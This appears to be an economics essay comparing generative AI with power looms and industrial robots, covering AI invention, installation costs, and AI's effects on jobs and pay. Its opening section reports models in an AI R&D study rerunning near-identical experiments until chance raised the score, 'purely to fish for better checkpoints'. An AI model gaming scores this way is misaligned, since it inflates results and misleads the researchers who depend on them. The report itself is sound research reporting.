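Another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested invention directly. It gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to devise a new way of training AI. The results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slowness, and the model seems to have got there by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's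 method didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still didn't match its method, so a lack of ideas was only part of the problem.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' human authors rejected both results.

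Models do much better when they can easily score their own attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception in another model. Each trial took about half an hour and was scored on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar case, in which AI sped up a piece of code used in protein research by more than 15 per cent over the best human version. The engineers who had set the problem called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better", which sounds like excellent variation. The same article contrasts this with Muon, a new training technique that people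 invented in 2024 and that cut the time to train a small language model by about a fifth.

### Proofs nobody had written

In 2026 AI models settled questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which suggests that they can do more than vary what they have seen. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the conjecture, announced the result on his blog in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!". In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, and Claude constructed one that doesn't, according to the blog Matemáticas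 y sus fronteras. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Few kinds of work are less repetitive than proving new theorems, but the individual steps often recur. Mathematicians have published an enormous number of proofs, and a model can learn from them which steps tend to help, much as it learns the patterns in boot descriptions. It then has to find a combination that works. Human mathematicians also combine known techniques, so it seems unfair to call the result mere remixing when a machine does it.

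Mathematical work is also unusually easy to check. Proof-checking programs can go through a formal proof step by step and reject it at the first error, so a model can try many ideas and keep one that passes. Owen and Bye's task had a numerical score as well, but each attempt took a lot of computing and luck could improve the score, which is how both models got inflated results. This difference may explain why AI could settle an old mathematical problem in the same season that it failed to match one recent paper on AI training. We should be a little careful with this comparison, because people publicise the problems AI solves much more than those it tries and fails to solve.

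### What "not repetitive" still predicts

Creative work is not repetitive in its specifics, since no two logos, novels or programs that people pay for are meant to be the same. But the structure of paid creative work is mostly repetitive, because clients tend to want something recognisable with their own details in it.

Whether work is repetitive used to be a good guide to whether machines could do it, because they needed either identical cases or written rules. It is a poor guide now. AI could design logos before it could transcribe music, and find the first proof of an old conjecture before it could write a good plan for a small experiment. Two other factors seem to predict better what AI can do: how many examples of similar work exist, and how quickly and reliably someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Advertisements, product descriptions, code and proofs have many examples, are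 easy to judge, or both. Long novels are hard to judge quickly and reliably, and so are research plans whose worth might not be clear for a year. These factors don't explain everything, since music transcription came later than logos even though there is plenty of sheet music to learn from and wrong notes are easy to spot.

Frey and Osborne's remaining defence of human creativity, that people have to choose the goal, has also weakened. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked the model for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and left the idea entirely to it. In one attempt it made a video with a twist ending, which he thought was about as good as a human expert's. This is a single demonstration by an enthusiast with early access, but the model did decide what to make.

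*Fountain* is still a hard case. The exhibition's organisers refused to show it in 1917, but it was voted the most influential work of modern art in a 2004 survey of 500 people in the British art world. No test available in 1917 would have shown a machine, or most people, that the urinal was worth keeping. Work of that sort probably remains well protected from automation, but very few illustrators, copywriters or programmers earn their living from it.

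## Whether machines stay put while software copies freely

How soon AI reaches the illustrators and copywriters whose work it can do depends on the cost of using it in one more place. Factory machines have been moved long distances, and running AI takes a great deal of money and equipment, so the popular argument that machines stay where they are installed while software copies itself without effort is only partly true.

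### Putting a robot to work

Suppose a jam factory wants a robot arm to lift jars off a conveyor belt and pack them into cases. The arm comes ready-made, but it can't be used right away. Engineers have to find room for it, bolt it to a floor that can take the load, and fit a gripper that suits the jar. They add guides so every jar stops in the same spot, a fence to keep people out of the way, and wiring so the arm stops when the belt does. Someone then programs the movements, runs trials until the arm stops breaking jars, and trains the staff. The factory also pays for maintenance and spare parts for as long as it keeps the robot. A second factory with taller jars could reuse the design and some of the program, but it would need its own arm, gripper, fence and trials.

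The arm is a fairly small part of the cost of installing an industrial robot. Around 2010 an arm with six joints cost about $80,000, and getting it to work in production cost perhaps another $200,000. LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a more recent guide from an engineering firm, gives a similar breakdown, with the arm and its controller at 25 to 35 per cent of the total. It says the most common reason companies go over budget is that they planned around the price of the arm.

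Some of the workers stay too. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives the example of a food manufacturer whose two robots do the work of six operators earning $25,000 each. Eliminating all six jobs would save $150,000 a year, but the article suggests assuming that about 25 per cent of the labour will remain, which would reduce the saving to roughly $112,500.

### How long the power loom took

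Lancashire mill owners faced the same kind of bill two hundred years ago. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the cost of setting up a mill with a hundred power looms at about £4,500. The looms cost £1,650, a little over a third of the total, and installing them cost another £202. The rest went on a steam engine (£750), shafts to carry its power to the looms (£275), a building (£1,400), and machines to prepare the yarn. Starting with a much smaller mill made little sense, because the smallest efficient steam engine could drive about a hundred looms.

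Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785 and spent about £30,000 on it without making a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful one in 1802. By Allen's estimates, power looms wove 1 per cent of British cotton cloth in 1812, 10 per cent in 1820, 55 per cent in 1832 and 95 per cent in 1845. Even in the country where it was invented, the commercially successful loom therefore took about thirty years to reach half of the industry.

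The looms also had to improve. Horrocks's loom averaged 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the thread across the cloth), while a good hand weaver averaged 65. His loom could compete only because mills ran twelve to fourteen hours a day and hired women at lower wages, and because a new machine for stiffening the yarn let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. Looms reached about 100 picks a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

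Whether a loom was worth installing depended heavily on the wages it saved. Allen calculates that Horrocks's loom needed to run at 33 picks a minute to undercut hand weavers, who were unusually well paid at the time. If their pay relative to other workers had been the same as around 1770, the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute, a speed that looms didn't reach until around 1820.

Ulster is something like a test of this. Power looms could weave linen with minor changes, and Ulster had close ties to Britain, yet its linen weavers were still working by hand in the 1840s. A mill owner could hire a man for a shilling a day, so power looms didn't pay. Wages rose after the Famine killed many people and drove others abroad, and mill owners brought in power looms in the 1850s.

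The looms could physically have been installed in Ulster, but the cost of doing so protected workers whose wages were low enough. Low wages offer much less protection against generative AI. An illustrator in a poor country who charges $10 for a logo is still expensive next to an image generator that her client can open in a browser.

### Machines that were not supposed to leave

Britain tried to keep its machines and skilled workers from going abroad. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws against this between 1695 and 1799, covering textiles and several other trades. Parliament lifted most of the restrictions on skilled workers in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843.

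The laws didn't work very well. Britain's first modern spinning factory opened in 1771. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), France had one by 1778, the Ruhr by 1784, and the United States by 1791. Clark also cites an estimate that two thousand British artisans had moved to the Continent by 1825, while emigrating was still illegal. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the power loom's design in 1810–11. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concluded that the bans had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

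Even after a machine left Britain, people abroad had to know how to assemble and run it. In 1783 a spinning mule, which spun many threads at once, reached Philadelphia from England, but a mechanic there named Joseph Hague couldn't put it together. Four decades later, British engineers disagreed before parliamentary committees about what the French needed to copy British machines. The London engineers, led by Henry Maudslay, thought drawings in encyclopaedias were enough, while the Manchester manufacturers thought a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just a model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said that the French had obtained English machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy argues that a country needed somebody who already understood a new technology to start using it. Once it had such people, it could pick up later improvements from drawings or samples.

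Polanyi's point about unspoken skill applies to the spinning mule, since much of what made it work was in the heads of mechanics, who had to travel with it. Generative AI seems different, because what a model has learned is in the file. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can produce the same pictures as the company that trained the model, without hiring any of its staff. Naur's argument suggests they might still need such people to improve it. The computer doesn't always have to be special. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. Such models are harder to keep within a country than looms, which British customs officers could look for by searching ships.

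### The same machines in different countries

Cotton mills were portable in the narrow sense that the same factory could be built in another country. By 1910 there were mills in most parts of the world, many of them using machinery bought from Britain. Clark found that a complete mill cost only 28 per cent more in China than in England and 38 per cent more in India, although both countries had to import the equipment and relied heavily on British mechanics to install it. A mill cost 63 per cent more in Russia, largely because of a steep import duty on machinery.

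Workers in most of these countries also earned far less than English ones. Clark calculated from the prices of labour, coal and equipment alone that Chinese mills should have been able to turn cotton into cloth for about half the English cost. But in 1911 Britain still had 40 per cent of the world's factory cotton spindles and 81 per cent of net exports of yarn and cloth.

Clark's explanation is that mills in low-wage countries used many more people to run the machines. He combined spindles and looms into one measure, the loom-equivalent, weighting each by the number of workers it needed in Britain. A worker in New England tended 2.97 loom-equivalents, and a worker in Greece 0.46. Counting only ordinary looms, a weaver tended eight in New England, 3.8 in Britain and 1.5 in China.

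| Country or region | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Predicted cost from input prices (England = 1) | Predicted cost allowing for staffing (England = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

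The last column fits what happened fairly well, since only Japan, India and China gave British exporters much competition.

An economist's natural reply is that it makes sense to use more people where people are cheap. But extra workers save money only if they get something more out of the machines or the cotton, and Clark worked out the most that they could save on machines. Let u be the extra output per machine that the extra workers produce, z the interest cost of the machinery divided by the cost of labour in Britain, and w(B)/w the British wage divided by the local wage. Measured against British staffing, extra workers then pay for themselves only up to

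u × (1 + z × w(B)/w).

Clark put z at 0.23. British wages were $5.00 and Chinese wages $0.54, and he allowed for Chinese mills getting 15 per cent more out of each machine. The limit is then 0.15 × (1 + 0.23 × 5.00/0.54), or about 0.47 extra workers for each British one. Chinese mills had 3.25 extra workers, so the higher output per machine explains only about a seventh of them. It probably explains less, because Clark found no sign that low-wage mills were getting more out of their machines in 1910. Those mills even used more workers for doffing (taking full spools off the spinning machines), although extra doffers didn't make the machines run faster.

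Clark concluded that local culture determined how much workers did. This part of his argument is weaker, because he arrived at culture by ruling out the things he could measure, and differences in management or workers' resistance to minding more looms would leave the same kind of gap. Other historians published replies, including Wilkins (1987), in *Efficiency and Management*, and Hanson (1988). Japan is also hard to explain with this theory, because its mills overcame within a generation whatever had held them back. By the 1920s they were getting about 15 per cent more yarn out of each spindle than British mills, and in the 1930s Japan overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth.

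Clark (2000) notes in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution* that the new industries were based on knowledge, which seemed to imply that they would spread very rapidly. People now expect the same of AI, for the same reason. The machines did spread, but often without the same results. Clark and Feenstra (2001) found in *Technology in the Great Divergence* that incomes around the world moved further apart after 1800 because the gap in how efficiently economies worked widened.

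### The cost of one more site

A simple formula shows what the popular argument gets right. Let D be the cost of developing a process, I the cost of installing it at one site, s the number of sites, n the total number of units that all the sites produce, and c the running cost of each unit. The cost per unit is

(D + sI)/n + c.

Suppose the jam company spent $2 million developing its packing robot. Each installation costs $280,000 and packs a million cases before it wears out, and each case costs another 5 cents in power, labour and repairs. If the company installs the robot at only one factory, each case costs ($2,000,000 + $280,000)/1,000,000 + $0.05, or $2.33. Now suppose that a program for writing product descriptions also cost $2 million to develop and costs 5 cents per use, but nothing to install.

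| Sites | Units | Robot, cost per unit | Software, cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | $2.33 | $2.05 |
| 10 | 10 million | $0.53 | $0.25 |
| 100 | 100 million | $0.35 | $0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | $0.332 | $0.052 |

At a single site, the robot and the software cost about the same. In both columns, the development cost per case shrinks to almost nothing as the process spreads to more sites, because the design of a robot installation is as non-rival as a program. But the robot can never cost less than 33 cents a case, because every additional million cases requires another $280,000 of equipment, while the software's cost keeps falling toward its running cost of 5 cents.

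The formula leaves out time, which may matter even more to workers. Reaching a hundred factories requires $28 million and sending engineers to each one. The software can reach a hundred customers on the day it comes out, which is why illustrators had less warning than weavers did.

The example favors software, though, because it assumes c is small and I is zero. If each use took 30 cents of computing, the software would cost 32 cents a unit at a hundred sites, and its advantage over the robot would nearly disappear.

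### What a use of AI costs

A word processor's maker pays nothing when a customer types another letter, but each request to a generative AI model requires new computation on expensive chips. This running cost has been falling extremely fast.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. In the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) gives an average fall in cost of 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

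Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found price falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a fall of only about 3-fold a year on a difficult mathematics contest. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

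Readers of their article raised two good objections. One pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Another argued that a finished job costs more than the model's answer because it includes failed attempts, checking, and a person who signs off the result, and expected the cost of reliable work to fall much more slowly. That seems right to me for novels or legal contracts, but it matters less for a picture on a café's menu, which the owner can check at a glance.

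AI answers have become cheaper, but total spending hasn't fallen, because people ask for far more of them and companies keep training larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that went to development, but development also requires physical chips, buildings and electricity. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by five American companies, which includes leases of up to thirty years and some spending unrelated to AI. Data centres also need land and a lot of power, and many American towns have voted against them.

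Generative AI still needs hardware, but not at each customer's site. A mill owner had to buy looms, which could only make cloth. A café owner who wants a logo buys no chips, and the chips that draw the logo can draft a tenancy agreement for someone on another continent a second later. Factory equipment usually serves one site and a narrow range of products. Many customers and many kinds of work share the cost of AI hardware, so that cost appears in the formula as part of the running cost c rather than as an installation cost at every site.

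### Why firms are still slow

Most American businesses do not yet use AI, which may mean that installing it is not free. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that put use at about a quarter of American businesses, and at more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

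These figures still show faster adoption than that of the power loom, which accounted for about 1 per cent of British cotton cloth ten years after Horrocks's patent. But the comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm can count as a user if it uses AI for a few letters, whereas Allen measured the share of cloth woven on power looms.

Firms also face installation costs when they adopt software. Suppose an insurer wants a model to handle claims. Its staff have to connect the model to old records, decide which claims a person must see, test it on past cases, and train the people who will check its work. Another insurer with different records has to do most of this again. In that respect the insurer resembles Clark's mill owners, who could buy the same machines as Lancashire's mills but couldn't match their results.

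Much creative work has little of this protection. A novelist who needs a book jacket doesn't have to connect the image generator to anything, and she can judge the result herself. Illustrators who sell single pictures to small clients and copywriters who sell product descriptions are therefore more exposed than the Census figure suggests. An illustrator inside a film studio, whose drawings have to match thousands of others and pass through several departments, is probably protected more like the insurer's staff.

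### Machines that share instructions

Some factory machines have long run on instructions that people could copy. A mill could duplicate the punched cards for a Jacquard pattern and use them on another loom of the same type. Numerical control made the instructions for metal cutting copyable too. In the late 1950s engineers at MIT developed APT, a programming language in which a programmer described a part's shape and the cutter's path in general terms. A second program then translated this description for a particular machine tool. A firm could send the description to a factory abroad, but the factory still needed the machine, the right cutters, and something to hold the metal still.

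Cards and tapes, including the tapes made by record-playback, each carried one pattern or one part. Newer robot models are meant to carry skills. Developers train them on recordings of people steering robots through many tasks, matched with camera images and instructions in words. The model learns to predict the next movements, much as a text model predicts the next word. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a model, π0.5, that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it made mistakes. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said its Gemini Robotics 1.5 could apply skills learned on one robot to others with different builds, including a humanoid, without separate training for each.

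If such models become reliable, they will cut a large part of the installation cost. The jam factory wouldn't need weeks of programming, or guides to stop every jar in the same spot, if the robot could pick up a jar from anywhere on the belt. If the cost per site fell from $280,000 to, say, $100,000, the minimum cost of packing a case would fall from 33 cents to 15, which is still three times the software's 5 cents.

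The rest of the cost is in the hardware, which can't be downloaded. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, models the cost of cheap, mid-range and expensive humanoid robots. It identifies the components that account for most of the cost and treats them as the main obstacle to building such robots cheaply in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise forecast in 2025 that the physical parts of scientific research would advance less than the digital parts by 2030.

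### A difference of degree

Factory machines and generative AI therefore differ in degree, as Jones's equation suggested, but the difference is very large. Automating a task with a tool in a browser tab instead of a $280,000 installation changes who can afford to do it.

The gap is closing in some ways. Robots are starting to share skills as programs do, and firms are running into installation costs as they try to build AI into complicated work. But the price of a given AI result has been falling about 13-fold a year, and nothing suggests that motors and grippers are getting cheaper nearly as fast. For now, the difference in cost is probably still growing.

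How easily automation can be copied depends on whether a customer can receive the finished work as a file, not on whether the work is creative or done in a factory. Payroll is routine work, but a supplier can sell the same payroll program to thousands of firms. A robot that carves a sculptor's design in marble needs physical equipment, just as one that packs jam does. Writers, illustrators and programmers deliver files, as do translators, bookkeepers and people who process insurance claims, while potters and dancers mostly don't.

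## What each kind of automation has done to jobs and pay

Generative AI can be copied cheaply and instantly, so it should be able to hurt workers sooner than looms or robots did. Economists know a good deal about how looms and robots harmed workers, but they have only about four years of evidence on generative AI, and little of it covers artists.

### Handloom weavers

For a while, machines made handloom weavers better off. Mechanised spinning produced cheap yarn faster than weavers could use it, so merchants in Lancashire around 1800 competed to hire them. Autor and colleagues' equation predicts this when a machine takes over one kind of work and people still have to do the work that goes with it. Earnings then fell. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that a cotton handloom weaver earned about 23 shillings a week in 1805, a little over 8 in 1820, and about 6 in the 1830s. Prices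 fell too, but weavers' purchasing power still dropped by well over half.

The power loom probably wasn't the main cause of the first collapse in handloom weavers' pay, since it wove only about 10 per cent of British cotton cloth in 1820. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and good pay had drawn in many people. Soldiers returning after 1815 and migrants from Ireland added to their number. Wood estimates that there were still about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820, when the worst of the fall in pay was over. The power loom then kept earnings from recovering and gradually took over the work, and the number of weavers fell to about 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850.

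Many weavers stayed in the trade after it no longer paid enough to live on. They worked at home and chose their own hours, and the mills preferred to hire women and young people, who cost less. Families often coped by sending their children to work in the factories while the father kept weaving. In 1835 Parliament rejected a bill to regulate weavers' wages.

### Sixty years of flat wages

Cheaper cloth made everyone else richer in the long run, but wages at first rose much more slowly than output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent and profits took a growing share of national income. Workers gained ground between 1840 and 1900, when real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich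 Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845, about when it was ending.

Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce. Factories needed a lot of investment and most savings came from profits, so profits had to rise before there was enough capital to raise the productivity of most workers. Other historians put more weight on population growth, the wars with France, and tariffs that kept bread expensive. The figures are also disputed, and Gregory Clark's wage series shows workers gaining earlier than Allen's does.

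Even a shorter pause in wage growth would have outlasted most weavers' working lives, so the higher wages of 1870 did little for someone who lost a trade in 1815. But the pause was in wages across the whole economy, most of which machines had not yet affected. Four years is also far too short to tell whether generative AI will cause another.

### Robots and the towns that build cars

The best-known estimate for modern factories comes from *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They compared 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, to see whether jobs and pay did worse between 1990 and 2007 in the zones more exposed to industrial robots.

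A zone's exposure to robots depends on which industries its people worked in before the robots arrived. For each industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo multiplied its share of local workers by the number of robots it added per thousand workers, adjusted for the industry's growth, then added up the results. If car makers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, a town with a quarter of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 5, and a town with one per cent would have 0.2.

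This method could mislead, because American firms might have bought robots when their industry was already in trouble. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured each industry's use of robots by its adoption of them in European countries that were ahead of the United States, since a local slump in Michigan can't have caused a French car maker to buy robots.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to zones with no exposure. The national falls were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42 per cent, because other places gained from cheaper goods. That is roughly six jobs lost per robot locally and three nationally. The national figures are less certain because they rely on a model of trade between zones.

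In Germany, which used far more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. German manufacturers mostly kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people. Job losses that fall on newcomers are therefore not unique to office work or AI.

### The freelance markets

The first measurements of harm from generative AI came from freelance websites, because clients there hire by the job and can stop at any time. These early studies mostly cover the first year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

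Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. The writers got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers with strong records on the site were not protected, and the best may have lost more than the others. Freelancers who worked with images had similar losses after image generators came out in 2022.

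Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job advertisements on a large freelancing site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to work they judged less exposed, such as video and audio editing. Advertisements for writing alone fell by about 30 per cent. Those for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent after image generators came out. Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for easily replaced skills, including writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 per cent below its earlier trend. Demand fell most for short jobs, while demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled.

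Work may not have fallen as much as advertisements did, because clients can also take their business off the site. The comparison groups are also out of date, because generative AI now makes video and audio. A study that began today would have trouble finding digital freelancers whose work AI hasn't affected.

Studies published in 2025 found more mixed effects. Carl Benedikt Frey, who worked on the 2013 forecast, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American localities by how much people used Google Translate. They estimated that without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023, so the technology was limiting their growth well before ChatGPT. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam found that after a stock-image marketplace began accepting AI pictures, buyers bought more pictures overall, but the number of artists selling pictures made without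 AI fell by slightly less than a quarter.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that, two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had had almost no effect on employees' pay or hours. They matched a survey of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing staff and programmers, to official records. The average effect was very unlikely to be larger than one or two per cent. Employers seldom cut salaries, and dismissing someone takes time and often money, whereas a client can stop ordering articles from a freelancer.

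### What payrolls show in 2026

The 2026 studies mostly cover employees, and most compare occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure.

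Overall employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

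Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, judging by requests to Anthropic's Claude, people mainly ask AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. The biggest problem is that exposed jobs employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 points to 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be hurting them because it does the kind of work universities teach. Jobs that don't require a degree show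 a similar gap, which counts against the first explanation. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is a less likely cause.

The French evidence looks much the same. Researchers at the Banque de France and HEC Paris used a language model to judge which tasks AI could do, and compared permanent hires in more and less exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The gap was nearly 21 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 for an older one, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* (2026).

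Among the same young workers, the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. An occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77. It would shrink by only five people a year, but it would have 28 fewer openings. This helps to explain why firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment, as Banque de France's *Generative AI* notes.

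A Swedish study made a stricter comparison, between young workers at the same employer whose jobs were more or less exposed to generative AI, so a firm's own troubles couldn't by themselves explain the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by 6.5 per cent relative to those in less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The researchers attributed most of the overall fall in job advertisements to a weak economy.

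Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in November, which MoneySense reported under the title *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to Head Topics' report of the same study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the whole decline. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since hiring in France also fell in the least exposed jobs, but by much less than in more exposed ones.

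The Burning Glass Institute, an American research group, and the non-profit RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as in 2005–19 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

This is weaker evidence about AI than the payroll comparison because, as the researchers acknowledge, a trend drawn through 2019 can't separate the effect of AI from those of higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A second, more specific finding is that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the wider economy. RAISE US is also not neutral, though its interests are mixed. Its partners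 include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), and its purpose is to help workers who lose out to AI.

### Writers, translators and illustrators

Few of these studies cover creative jobs in much depth. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, covers them most fully. It compares the American occupations with the highest and lowest scores for how useful Microsoft's chatbot Copilot is to them. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4 per cent in the high-scoring group and fell by about 1 per cent in the low-scoring group. Within the high-scoring group, employment rose in some occupations that work with words and fell in others.

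| Occupation | Employment, 2019–24 | Average pay, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | +9% | +20% |
| Writers and authors | +4% | +16% |
| Editors | −1% | +19% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −6% | +70% |
| Interpreters and translators | −9% | +14% |
| Proofreaders | −33% | +22% |

American consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent over the same years. Writers and translators earned more in dollars, but writers' pay lost about 5 per cent of its purchasing power and translators' about 7 per cent. The 70 per cent rise in journalists' pay is too large to be an ordinary pay rise, and probably reflects a change in who was counted as a journalist. Fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne had rated at high risk of automation, more than doubled in number.

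The table can't show how much of this change AI caused. The period it covers includes the pandemic and falls mostly before ChatGPT, and proofreaders were losing work to spellcheckers and newspaper closures long before 2022. The data also stop in 2024, before the release of today's most capable models.

More seriously, these official figures leave out the self-employed, as ADP's payrolls do. Most American writers and a large share of illustrators work for themselves, so someone who lost half her commissions in 2023 would not appear in the table. The freelance studies found that demand for writing fell in the same years that the official count of employed writers rose. Both can be true, since a publisher may keep its staff writers and buy fewer articles from outside. Nobody has combined the two sets of figures to estimate what has happened to writers as a whole.

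The evidence on illustrators is even thinner. Broady and colleagues did not examine illustration or graphic design, and demand for pictures is measured mainly in the early freelance studies. Many artists report losing work, but these reports lack a comparison group. Musicians, actors and novelists are also mostly missing from the research. The evidence on programmers is better and less favourable. The Stanford and Swedish studies both include software development among the occupations where young people have lost ground.

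The popular argument implies that creative workers should be faring differently from other people whose work AI can do. No study has tested that directly. Young people are losing ground in occupations including customer service and programming, and the French list of most exposed jobs includes journalists and translators as well as word-processing operators.

### How the losses compare

Generative AI has spread faster than the power loom or the robot, but its measured effects on employees are so far smaller than the weavers' losses. Weavers' earnings fell by almost two-thirds in fifteen years, and then about half of their jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1840. Generative AI opened a 19 per cent gap in under four years, but only among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, who make up a small part of the workforce. Freelance demand responded within months. Like the weavers, freelancers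 sell by the piece and have no salary to cushion a fall in price.

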